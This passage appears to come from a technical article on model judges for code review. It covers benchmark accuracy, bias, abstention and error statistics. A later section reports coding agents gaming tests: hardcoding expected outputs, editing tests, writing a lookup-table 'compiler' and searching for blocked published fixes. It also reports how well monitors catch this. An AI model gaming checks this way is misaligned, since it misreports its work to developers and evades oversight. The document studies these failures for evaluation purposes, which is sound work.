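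Asking the same judge again is much simpler. It shows whether the answer varies by chance, but it won't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

### A forced answer or permission to abstain

Bhandari and colleagues, who studied agents that work through a computer's command line, gave their judge a rubric of 28 kinds of bad behaviour and required an answer for each. Thirteen items came from an earlier study and 15 were new. The judge read the task and the full record of an attempt, but was not told whether the attempt had succeeded. It handled the two sets of items in separate calls and went through each attempt twice, and the researchers averaged the results.

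Several items concern faults that have already come up in the bill splitter's tests. "Tests cannot fail" covers tests that would pass even if the code were wrong. "Expected values from the code" would apply to a test that copied 333, 333, 333 from the faulty function. Others cover repeating a failed command, leaving requirements untested and claiming more than the checks showed.

The judge marks an item true only if it finds specific evidence of the behaviour, and otherwise marks it false. This discourages vague accusations, but "false" covers both attempts with no fault and attempts where the evidence was inconclusive. That may be acceptable for counting bad habits over 360 attempts, but in a decision about whether to merge a change, missing evidence would count in the change's favour.

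A third answer, "cannot tell", avoids this. For the bill splitter, the judge could give this answer about the payment screen if it could not see the rest of the project, and about the leftover cents if nobody had decided how to handle them. Each abstention leaves work for a person or another check, so a judge that abstains too often saves little time. The prompt should ask the judge to state what is missing, so that someone can run the test or ask the product owner.

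### What happens to the verdict

The best design also depends on how people will use the verdict, because the same mistake can have very different consequences.

| Use | After a false acceptance | After a false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Comment for a person | The person may still find the fault, but may also read less carefully | Someone spends time on a fault that does not exist |
| Gate on merging | A faulty change can go in without anyone reading it | A good change waits for a person to step in |
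| Choice among attempts | A faulty attempt may beat a correct one | No harm if another correct attempt wins |
| Reward in training | The model learns to write more code with that fault | The model learns to avoid a valid solution |

**Comments.** Anthropic's product posts comments and leaves approval to a person. Trębacz and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's code reviewer, suggest judging the value of a comment by

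P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

A reviewer should include a comment only if it is expected to save more time than it takes up. Suppose a comment about the payment screen has a 50% chance of being right and would save 60 minutes, while checking it takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. Its expected value is 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. A comment on a variable name might be right 90% of the time but save only 4 minutes. With the same checking and false alarm times, its expected value is 3.6 − 5 − 1 = −2.4 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out even though it is probably correct.

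OpenAI accepted that its reviewer would miss some faults in order to reduce false alarms, because people stop using a tool that raises too many. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. OpenAI reported these figures itself, and a change to the code doesn't prove that the comment was right.

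**Gates.** Cloudflare lets its coordinator approve or block a merge. The coordinator still approves an otherwise clean change with a single warning, withdraws approval if several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, and blocks the merge for any critical finding. A person can override the block by commenting "break glass". When checking changes against the company's written engineering rules, Cloudflare withholds approval or blocks a merge only if a change breaks a "MUST" in a rule that is already enforced. Approved rules that are not yet enforced produce only recommendations.

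Vercel's gate uses a model to judge whether a change is risky rather than whether it is correct. Changes to payments or authentication always go to a person, while low-risk ones such as styling can merge without human review. Vercel prefers wrong "high" labels, which cause one unnecessary review, to wrong "low" labels, which let risky code merge without human review. If the model's output is invalid, the change goes to a person.

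Vercel reverted none of 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, which by its calculation is compatible with a true revert rate of up to 0.6%. But it reverted only 2 of 513 low-risk changes that people did review, so the result mainly suggests that the model was good at picking safe changes. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% of pull requests at the company, which makes customer-service software, are approved automatically with no human reviewer.

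**Choosing among attempts.** With Qwen3-Coder, at least one of the 16 attempts passed for 65.6% of the problems, and the judge, using the rubric, picked a passing one for 54.2%. It missed a passing attempt for 11.4%. Every attempt failed for the other 34.4%, so the chosen attempt still needs a separate decision on whether to accept it.

Bhandari and colleagues had a judge choose an agent's next action from four or eight options at every step. With eight options, the success rate of one agent, Qwen3.6, rose from 47.5% to 55.2%. The judges were stronger models than the agent, which may explain part of the gain, and the models together wrote more than eight times as much text.

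A bad choice can also spoil an attempt that would otherwise succeed. In one task, the agent had to merge user data and label the sources `source_a`, `source_b` and `source_c`. The judge passed over five scripts that had the right labels but did not run, and chose one that used `a`, `b` and `c` because that script ran its own code immediately. The judge later approved the submission because the agent's own check had passed. The final result failed, although the agent had succeeded in all four runs without a judge.

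In training, a judge's verdicts can serve as a reward that makes a model more likely to write the kind of code the judge approved. Trębacz and colleagues think such a judge should try to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. The judge can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of everyday changes often has to work from incomplete requests.

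They advise against using one judge for both jobs. A model trained too hard to score well with its judge might learn to write overly cautious or stylised code, which would be harder to review.

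## Measuring how far a model judge can be trusted

A team needs to know how often a judge is wrong before relying on it for any of these jobs. Many studies that measure this take their reference labels, the verdicts they treat as true, from tests. They count code as correct if it passes and wrong if it fails, so they measure how well the judge predicts test results.

Labelling code by tests alone is a problem for anyone who wants a judge to decide what tests can't. Suppose a study labelled bill-splitting functions with only the 900-cent test. The function that loses a cent would be labelled correct, and a judge that rejected it would be marked wrong. A judge with a perfect score would agree with the test on every function, so it would add nothing to the test.

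Labels from tests are more useful when those tests are stronger than the ones the code has already passed. They also suit a judge used in place of tests that are too slow to run. The alternative is people's verdicts, such as those of the maintainers in METR's study, but these cost more and differ from person to person.

### Judges compared with tests

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming-contest problems. One answer in each pair was right and the other wrong, and the judge had to pick the right one without running any code, so guessing would score 50%. The answers were programs in 2,103 pairs, repairs to faulty programs in 2,409, and unit tests, each consisting of an input and its expected output, in 840. The labels saying which answer was right came from each problem's tests for programs and repairs, and from the known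 correct outputs for unit tests. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of five judges got right.

| Judge | Programs | Repairs | Unit tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 85 | 79 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 83 | 77 | 80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 72 | 54 | 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58 | 66 | 53 | 59 |
| Self-Taught-70B | 57 | 60 | 52 | 56 |

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer did much better than the others. One of them, Qwen3-8B, beat Self-Taught-70B, a model almost nine times its size that Meta had trained specifically to judge.

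Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right program in 99% of the easy pairs and 62% of the hard ones. But Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many of the best judges got a pair right, so those judges were bound to do badly on the hard pairs. Comparing results by the model that wrote the code is more useful. Twelve judges averaged 79% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. A judge that did well on code from an older model may therefore do worse on code from a newer one.

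Picking the better of two programs is also easier than deciding whether to accept one. When ten of the judges scored each program separately from 1 to 5, the correct and incorrect programs in a pair got the same score about half the time. In those cases, any pass mark would accept both or reject both, which is wrong for one of them.

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge one function at a time, which is closer to a reviewer's decision. The models judged 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and the rest by the same eight models. The labels come from tests, but the researchers first removed problems whose reference solution failed its own tests, and another 27 whose tests an empty or dummy function could pass.

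GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall. In Java, it accepted 72% of the functions that passed the tests and 50% of those that failed. In Python, it accepted 46% and 35%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of verdicts agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely, was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python.

Some of these disagreements were not the judge's fault. Crupi and colleagues read a sample of wrongly accepted functions from all eight judges. The judge had missed a bug in 37% of cases and lacked information about the surrounding code in 32%. In another 27%, the written requirement was ambiguous, so the judge may have used a different reading from the one behind the tests. A few functions in the sample of wrongly rejected ones were in fact faulty, but the tests had not caught the faults.

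The researchers also checked whether correct verdicts came from understanding the code. They took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted and made two altered copies of each, one with a planted bug and one with a harmless edit, such as a renamed variable. GPT-4-turbo rejected at least 88% of the buggy copies in each language, but it also rejected 21% of the harmless Java copies and 36% of the harmless Python ones. It may therefore have rejected some of the buggy copies without noticing the bug.

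### Checking code against a written requirement

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, asked three models whether pieces of code met written requirements. The code consisted of reference solutions from three benchmarks with over 700 problems in total, and Jin and Chen treated every solution as correct. This table gives the percentage of solutions that each model accepted on one of the benchmarks, HumanEval.

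| What the prompt asked for | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 52.4 | 59.1 | 78.0 |
| Yes or no, then an explanation | 22.0 | 56.7 | 69.5 |
| Yes or no, then an explanation and a fix | 11.0 | 53.0 | 67.0 |
| A list of obligations, then a check of each | 72.0 | 67.7 | 82.9 |
| A description of required and actual behaviour, then a comparison | 85.4 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

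The three models accepted between 52% and 78% of the correct solutions when given the plain yes-or-no prompt. Asking for an explanation and a fix made all three reject more correct solutions. Jin and Chen think such requests lead a model to assume that the code has a defect.

No prompt was best in every case. On a second benchmark, MBPP, asking for a list of obligations lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 63.7% to 48.3%, while asking for an explanation raised Claude's from 56.9% to 66.1%. So a team can't assume a prompt that helped one model will help another.

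These numbers also cover only false rejection. All the code was correct, so a judge that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The prompts with higher scores may have made the models more accurate or only more lenient. A follow-up by Jin and Chen (2026), *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, therefore paired each correct solution with a buggy one. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that models can reject a lot of correct code while also accepting buggy code. Asking for explanations and corrections again led to more misjudgments. Jin and Chen suggest running the judge's proposed fix and the original code through the same tests, which can expose an unfounded rejection.

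### Newer models and changes that passed their tests

Most of those judges are now old. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three current Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The study is also closer to the situation of someone reviewing a change, because all 90 changes it used had already passed a set of tests. AI agents had made these changes to Django for problems in SWE-bench Verified.

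The initial labels came from SWE-ABS, a stronger set of tests for the same problems. A change that failed these tests counted as wrong, which gave 60 wrong changes and 30 correct ones. AI agents and the researchers then rechecked every label against written rules and altered 11. Eight changes went from wrong to correct, seven of them because the stronger test required a detail that the problem description did not specify, such as the name of a helper function. Three went from correct to wrong because the official fix handled some input that the change did not. This left 55 wrong changes and 35 correct ones.

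Shen and colleagues rechecked all the labels, including those the judges had agreed with. If they had rechecked only the disagreements, each correction could only have turned a judge's apparent mistake into a success, and the judges would have looked better than they were.

The judges could read the project, run commands and write their own tests, but they had no internet access. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. The table gives the share of wrong changes that each model accepted.

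| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The judges accepted fewer wrong changes at higher effort, though the evidence for Sonnet was too weak to rule out chance. Even the best setting accepted nearly half of the wrong changes. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the judges accepted 290 of 495 wrong changes (59%) and rejected 27 of 315 correct ones (9%). These judges were too lenient, whereas the models in Jin and Chen's first study rejected too much.

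By the count of Shen and colleagues, the stronger tests reject 16.7% of the Django changes that pass the ordinary ones. At the average error rates, the share of wrong changes among those a judge approves would be about

(0.167 × 0.586) / (0.167 × 0.586 + 0.833 × 0.914) ≈ 0.11

So a review would reduce the share of wrong changes from 16.7% to about 11%. This estimate is rough because the 16.7% comes from labels that nobody had rechecked. Reviews cost an average of about 9 cents with Opus and half a cent with Haiku, so even this modest improvement could be worth paying for, but it would not justify merging every change the judge approves.

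Some of the labels are in doubt. For 32 of the 55 changes labelled wrong, the problem description may not require the behaviour that the stronger test checks. If a project hasn't decided what that behaviour should be, a judge that accepts the change has not clearly made a mistake. Without those 32 changes, the data no longer show that high effort beats low effort for any of the three models, but with only 23 wrong changes left, a real difference would be hard to detect.

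Django is also a well-known public project, so the models may remember its code. Shen and colleagues asked Opus to write the official fixes from the problem descriptions alone, and found that remembering a fix was correlated with accepting wrong changes. The error rates may therefore differ for a company's private code.

### Labels from people

A few studies from 2026 compare model judges with human verdicts, but mostly on narrower questions than whether to accept a change. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build whole projects, several people and a model judge decided whether each submission broke an explicit requirement. The judge agreed with the majority verdict, which was used as the label, in 85.2% of cases. Its kappa was 0.71, far above GPT-4-turbo's kappas of 0.21 and 0.10 against tests. However, whether a submission breaks an explicit rule is less open to interpretation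 than whether its code is correct.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a model judge to decide whether a reported security fault matched a known one. Two doctoral students in security labelled 50 reports without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48. Both of the judge's errors were false rejections. The researchers also checked every match it had accepted in the full evaluation and found only one false acceptance. However, this judge could compare each report with evidence about the known fault, which a reviewer of new code doesn't have.

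*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) covers merge conflicts, which arise when two programmers edit the same code and someone has to combine their versions. The judge decided whether a model's combined version matched the developer's. On 292 cases with human labels, people agreed every time the judge accepted a version, but the judge accepted only 64.6% of the versions they considered good. The researchers therefore treat its scores as a lower bound on how often models succeed. Yet the judge also accepted 4 of the 5 versions that failed an automatic check of the code's structure, which shows that a judge can be very strict about one kind of fault and miss another that a simple program would catch.

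Model judges can also report errors where experts see none. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) had models look for errors in code comments that other models had written. For many types of error, experts almost never agreed with the errors the judges reported. The judges were especially prone to calling a comment too generic or short on detail.

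These results don't show how often a judge would agree with a maintainer about merging a change. That decision depends on explicit requirements as well as matters such as readability and the project's plans, and a judge may be much better at assessing some of these than others.

### Order, wording and repeated runs

A judge's verdict should not depend on anything unrelated to the code. To measure the effect of order, researchers show the judge each pair twice, swapping the two programs the second time. Let a₁ be the judge's accuracy when the right program comes first and a₂ its accuracy when the right program comes second. Then

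overall accuracy = (a₁ + a₂) / 2

share of verdicts for the first program = (a₁ + 1 − a₂) / 2

A judge with no preference for either position chooses the first program half the time. Jiang and colleagues found that the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge in their study, was the least affected.

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, also studied the effect of prompt wording, using the CodeJudgeBench pairs and their test-based labels. They added short notes to the prompt about the two answers and left the code unchanged. One note described the first answer as confident and constructive in tone and the second as hesitant. Others called the first answer a refined revision of the second, or longer and more detailed. The table gives results in percent for one judge, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, on pairs of programs.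 The last two columns are calculated with the formulas above.

| Note about the first program | Accuracy, right program first | Accuracy, right program second | Overall accuracy | Chose the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 44.3 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| Confident tone | 92.6 | 8.4 | 50.5 | 92.1 |
| Refined revision | 86.9 | 16.8 | 51.9 | 85.1 |
| Longer and more detailed | 30.4 | 72.1 | 51.2 | 29.1 |

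With the note about tone, the judge chose the first program almost every time, and its overall accuracy was no better than guessing. Someone who always put the right program first would wrongly conclude that the note had raised the judge's accuracy from 61% to 93%.

Zhao and colleagues measured consistency by giving the judge the same prompt twice and counting how often the two verdicts matched. Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B repeated its verdict on 58.6% of the pairs of programs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Adding the note about tone raised this to 86.1%. The judge became more consistent because it was following the note, so a high repeat rate doesn't show that a judge is right.

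Qwen2.5-Coder-3B is a very small model that could barely do the task, so better judges may be harder to sway. Zhao and colleagues also report results for Qwen3-4B and a GPT model, but at least one set is probably wrong. With the right answer first, each of the 11 notes changed Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy by the same amount as the GPT model's, to two decimal places, on all three tasks. Two different models are unlikely to produce 33 identical changes. Qwen3-4B also gave a usable verdict only 44% of the time, and the accuracy figures leave out the rest.

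If a judge sees only one change at a time, a team can't test it by swapping the order of changes, but can still make harmless edits, as Crupi and colleagues did, and count how often the verdict changes. For example, the team could rename a variable in the bill splitter or add "a senior engineer has checked this" to the description.

Crupi and colleagues also looked at whether models favour their own code. For each judge and each source of code, they calculated

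bias = (functions accepted − functions that passed the tests) / functions judged

A positive score means the judge accepted too many functions. In Java, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.41 on its own code and between 0.19 and 0.35 on the other models' code. The researchers considered this preference for its own code negligible in size. On human-written code it scored −0.47, and all the other judges also scored below zero.

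They interpret this as a tendency to underrate code that people wrote, but part of the difference comes from how they set up the comparison. They kept only problems whose human-written solution passed the tests, so a judge's only possible error on this code was to reject a correct solution, and its score could not rise above zero. The −0.47 means that GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the correct human-written methods. It rejected only 28% of all passing Java methods, so it may have been harsher on human code. But the human solutions also covered problems that the models had failed to solve, and code for harder problems may be harder to judge.

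### Letting the judge decline to answer

A model judge may give a confident verdict even when it has no basis for one. *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) studies a judge that can decline to give a verdict in such cases. It builds on MARCH, an existing system that compares two programs using three copies of a language model. The first reads a program and assesses it. The second turns that assessment into claims to check, and the third checks them without seeing the first copy's reasoning. MARCH then picks the program with more claims that pass the check.

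This system performed very badly on CodeJudgeBench, whose labels come from tests. It declared a tie in 78% to 95% of comparisons, often because it used the same questions for both programs. For example, if two programs split a bill and one loses a cent, both may still return one share per person, so checking for that can't separate them. Checking whether the shares of a 1000-cent bill add up to 1000 would reveal the error.

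Aly and colleagues therefore made the system withhold its verdict whenever the questions for both programs were identical. This test needs no reference labels, and the system can apply it before checking any claims. In the table, coverage is the share of comparisons the system still answered. The last column shows results for the same model when it was simply asked which program was correct.

| Difficulty | Accuracy, always answering | Coverage when it may decline | Accuracy on those it answered | Accuracy, model asked directly |
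|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 28.7% | 62.5% | 43.5% | 94.3% |
| Medium | 21.2% | 54.3% | 35.4% | 75.0% |
| Hard | 13.5% | 37.9% | 28.9% | 45.1% |
| All | 20.7% | 50.6% | 36.9% | 73.4% |

Letting the system decline comparisons raised its accuracy from 20.7% to 36.9%, but it answered only about half of them. Out of 100 comparisons, it originally got about 21 right. When allowed to decline, it answered about 51 and got about 19 right (0.506 × 0.369 ≈ 0.187). Declining the other 49 therefore lost only about 2 correct answers, so the system mostly declined comparisons it would have gotten wrong.

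Someone still has to decide those 49, which include a larger share of the hard comparisons than of the easy ones, so that person will probably need more time per verdict than the average suggests. The single model got about 73 out of 100 right without declining any. A team should therefore compare a judge that may decline with a simpler judge that always answers, as well as with its own earlier version.

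### Checking a judge on a team's own changes

Published error rates may not apply to another project, so a team should measure its judge on its own code. Suppose a team picks 200 changes at random from those that passed its tests. Experienced reviewers label each one without seeing the judge's verdict, and find 140 acceptable and 60 not. The judge gives these verdicts (the numbers are invented):

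| Label from people | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 126 | 14 | 140 |
| Not acceptable | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 200 |

The three basic rates follow directly:

accuracy = (126 + 48) / 200 = 87%

false rejection = 14 / 140 = 10%

false acceptance = 12 / 60 = 20%

The 20% rests on only 60 changes, so the true rate could be quite different. A 95% Wilson interval gives a plausible range for it. With p = 0.2, n = 60 and z = 1.96, the value that corresponds to 95% confidence,

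centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) ≈ 0.218

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) ≈ 0.100

The interval for the judge's false acceptance rate therefore runs from about 12% to 32%. To make it about half as wide, the team would need roughly four times as many unacceptable changes. The formula also works when a judge has made no mistakes. If the judge had accepted none of 20 unacceptable changes, its true false acceptance rate could still be as high as 16%.

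**Why accuracy misleads.** Since 70% of the changes are acceptable, a judge that approved everything would be 70% accurate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by working out how often the judge and the people would agree by chance. The judge accepts 69% of the changes (138 of 200) and the people accept 70%, so

chance agreement = 0.69 × 0.70 + 0.31 × 0.30 = 0.576

kappa = (0.87 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576) ≈ 0.69

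The judge that approved everything would have a kappa of 0. The judge in *ProjDevBench* was slightly less accurate than this one, at 85.2%, but had a slightly higher kappa, at 0.71. Those two figures imply that its chance agreement was only about 49%, so less of its accuracy could be due to luck.

Judges with similar kappas can also differ in important ways. A second judge that accepted all 140 acceptable changes and 26 of the 60 unacceptable ones would also have an accuracy of 87%, and its kappa would be about 0.65, close to the first judge's 0.69. But it would let through 43% of the unacceptable changes, more than twice as many as the first judge. A team that plans to merge whatever the judge approves should look at the false acceptance rate first.

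The consequences also depend on what share of the changes are unacceptable. The next table varies that share and keeps the first judge's error rates fixed.

| Unacceptable changes | Accuracy | Bad changes among those accepted | Good changes among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.5% | 1% | 70% |
| 30% | 87% | 9% | 23% |
| 60% | 84% | 25% | 8% |

The judge's accuracy barely depends on the share of code changes that are bad, but that share strongly affects how far its approvals and rejections can be trusted. When only 5% of changes are bad, most rejections are mistakes, and people may start to ignore them. When 60% are bad, a quarter of the approved changes should have been rejected.

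**The labels need checking as well.** If two people label each change independently, the team can calculate kappa to see how much they disagree. METR found that even maintainers' verdicts are noisy, so a judge that differs from one reviewer may not be wrong. When the reviewers settle their disagreements, they should also reconsider some of the labels the judge agreed with, for the reason Shen and colleagues give. If a verdict takes 10 minutes, each reviewer needs about 33 hours to label 200 changes.

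**Permission to decline needs its own check.** Suppose the team lets the judge answer "cannot tell", and it does so for 50 of the 200 changes. If it declined at random, those 50 would include about 3 of the 12 bad changes it had accepted before. If they include 8, the judge is declining where it is more likely to be wrong, and only 4 bad changes are still accepted. The team must then decide whether catching 8 more bad changes is worth 50 extra human reviews.

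The team should repeat the check after changing the judge's model, prompt or effort setting, or the information the judge receives. Jin and Chen found that adding a request for explanations to the prompt could by itself cut GPT-4o's acceptance of correct code by more than half. The team should also repeat the check when it adopts a new coding agent, because the judges that Jiang and colleagues tested did much better on one model's programs than on another's.

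Between full checks, the team can have people review a small random sample of the changes the judge accepts. Authors usually complain about a false rejection, but a false acceptance may go unnoticed until the code fails.

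## Whether code can win approval without being correct

The error rates in the previous section were measured on code that nobody had written to win a judge's approval. A judge that accepts 20% of a team's unacceptable changes today may accept more once programmers, or a model in training, learn what it approves. Gaming, or reward hacking, means satisfying a check without doing what the check was meant to ensure. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents that game tests, and some of it shows how well a model judge can catch them.

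### How coding agents game tests

Suppose an agent must make the original bill splitter pass two tests, one with 900 cents and one with 1000, each among 3 people. It could write this:

```python
def split_evenly(total, n):
    if (total, n) == (1000, 3):
        return [334, 333, 333]
    return [total // n] * n
```

Both tests pass, but a bill of 1001 cents still loses two cents. The agent could also edit the second test so that it expects 333, 333, 333.

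Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured such behaviour in *ImpossibleBench*, using tasks that no agent can pass honestly. They altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the written requirement, told agents to follow the requirement and leave the tests alone, and counted every pass as gaming. For the bill splitter, an altered test might expect 900 cents to split into 300, 300 and 301. When one expected value was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve whole projects, but 2.9% of the small contest problems. In a related set of project tasks, where two tests contradicted each other, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used more varied methods, including code that recognised the test's input.

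Some of these passes are less damning than they look, because a user might want an agent to repair a wrong test. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) make this point in *EvilGenie* and mostly use problems that agents can solve honestly. They gave three commercial agents 154 hard contest problems, along with most of the tests and permission to edit any file. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, OpenAI's Codex gamed the tests once, Anthropic's Claude Code three times and Google's Gemini CLI once. On the other nine, where the agents gamed the tests four, three and two times respectively, the tests contradicted the problem or accepted only one of several valid answers, like a test that requires 1,000 cents to be split 333, 333, 334 when nobody has said who pays the extra cent. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference suggests that faulty tests encourage gaming as well as reject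 good code.

Gaming can also be hard to separate from failure. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large tasks, from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads data files to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could run tests that covered one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combined the same features. For the bill splitter, the visible tests might check refunds and leftover cents separately, and a hidden test would refund 1000 cents to 3 people. The measure of gaming is

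gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

All the agents could pass nearly all the visible tests. The gap was larger for weaker models and for larger programs. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. One agent plainly gamed the tests by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs. But an agent that tried and failed to make the features work together would also have a gap.

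In *EvilGenie*, fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven gamed the tests, three used a shortcut that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a case. Hidden tests are therefore good at exposing wrong code but can't show why it is wrong. A reviewer can reject the change either way, but a team that wants to know whether its agent games tests needs other evidence, which a model judge could help provide.

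### How well model judges detect gaming

Gabor and colleagues asked seven models to judge 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code. Each model saw the problem and the final code, and classified the code as test gaming, a shortcut or an honest attempt. The table shows the errors made by five of the models.

| Judge | False accusations, clear problems | Misses, clear problems | False accusations, ambiguous problems | Misses, ambiguous problems |
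|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

On the clear problems, GPT-5 as judge had no known misses and falsely accused one of about 286 submissions that were not gaming. The low rate of false accusations is well supported, since this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

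The lack of misses is much weaker evidence. The paper reports 12 gamed submissions, but its tables add up to 11, and only four of those were on clear problems. By the interval formula in the previous section, a judge that misses none of four cases could still have a true miss rate of up to 49%. Also, people mostly hand-checked submissions that a judge or another automatic check had flagged, so if a gamed submission escaped all of these checks, nobody counted it as a miss.

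Model-based monitors do worse on larger codebases. Zhong and colleagues found that they caught 86% to 89% of attempts to game the tests on contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on tasks from real projects. A change to a real project can touch several files, and a reviewer needs to know the project to recognize an illegitimate edit. These figures do not measure how often the monitors flagged legitimate code.

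METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which Gabor and colleagues cite for comparison, gives both kinds of error. METR found gaming in 18 of 789 runs, with a false accusation rate of 4.6% and a miss rate of 16.7%. If both rates apply to those runs, the judge caught 15 of the 18 and wrongly accused about

0.046 × 771 ≈ 35

of the others. About 7 in 10 accusations were then false, so someone has to read each flagged run before acting on it.

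A team can make a judge stricter or more lenient by changing the score at which it flags code, but the actual rate of false alarms may differ from the intended one. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested four judges on 1,577 pieces of code, with each threshold set to flag 5% of honest code. The judges caught between 67% and 87% of the gaming, but their actual false alarm rates ranged from 3.5% to 11.1%.

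Judging every run can take a lot of resources, and a simple search can narrow the work. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small coding agent from Microsoft Research and a two-stage check of its behaviour. A program first searched the record of each run for suspicious actions, such as edits to test files, and flagged 21.3% of the runs. Three models then voted on only the flagged runs, and the majority confirmed attempted gaming in about 2.5% of all runs.

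The three models agreed on 93% of their verdicts, with a kappa of about 0.75, but they could still have made the same mistakes. The count also leaves out any attempt that the first search did not flag. None of the confirmed attempts succeeded, because the system that ran the agent blocked them. For example, if an agent overwrote a test, the system restored the original before grading.

The record of a run can reveal behavior that the final code doesn't. In *Coding or Cheating*, Gui (2026) gave nine recent models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, after removing the published fixes from the environment and blocking the internet. Nearly every model still searched for the published answer on some tasks, mostly the hardest. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, because its only flagged search was on a task about installed software, where Gui considers such searches ordinary engineering.

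The searches could not succeed, so at least one model gave up and worked out the fix itself. A judge that read only the resulting code would have found nothing to object to. If the search had succeeded, the code might even have been correct. The model's benchmark score would then have been misleading, but a maintainer who needed a working fix would have had less reason to complain.

### Whether judges can be gamed as well

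A judge is itself a check, so code might win its approval without being correct. The argument that this will happen has three premises:

1. The judge accepts some incorrect code.
2. Its mistakes follow a pattern, so some kinds of incorrect code get through more often than others.
3. A person or a training process uses the judge's verdicts to choose or shape the code.

If all three hold, the judge will review more and more of the kinds of incorrect code it tends to accept, so a false acceptance rate measured beforehand will be too low.

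Nobody disputes that judges accept incorrect code. The current models that Shen and colleagues tested accepted 59% of the wrong changes.

It is harder to show that the mistakes follow a pattern, since a judge could also err at random. One way to find out is to check whether different judges accept the same incorrect programs. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) does this with three fairly small models. Separately, they accepted 44.5%, 60.0% and 25.7% of the incorrect programs. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept

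0.445 × 0.600 × 0.257 ≈ 6.9%

All three judges accepted 16.4% of the programs labelled incorrect. The strictest judge accepted 25.7%, so the overlap could not have been larger than that, and it was about halfway between the values for unrelated and completely shared mistakes. Wrong labels could explain part of the overlap, because any competent judge would approve a good program that faulty tests had rejected. Larger models may share fewer mistakes. Still, some incorrect programs were evidently more likely than others to win these judges' approval.

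How a team uses a judge's verdicts determines whether they influence which code is written or chosen. A judge that comments once on a finished change has no influence on the code it is shown. A judge that controls merging does if authors can resubmit rejected changes, and one that picks the best of several attempts favours whichever looks most convincing. Training a model on the judge's verdicts repeats that selection many thousands of times.

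Using a judge to choose among only a few attempts may do little good or harm. Kim and colleagues trained a judge to choose among three attempts at each SWE-bench Verified problem. Given all three at once, it picked a passing attempt for 61.4% of the problems, about the same as choosing at random (61.5%). Comparing every pair raised the figure to 62.8%.

### Resubmitting a rejected change

Suppose a judge accepts a wrong change with probability a, and the author submits the change up to k times. If the judge's mistakes are independent from one submission to the next, the chance that it accepts the change at least once is

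1 − (1 − a)^k

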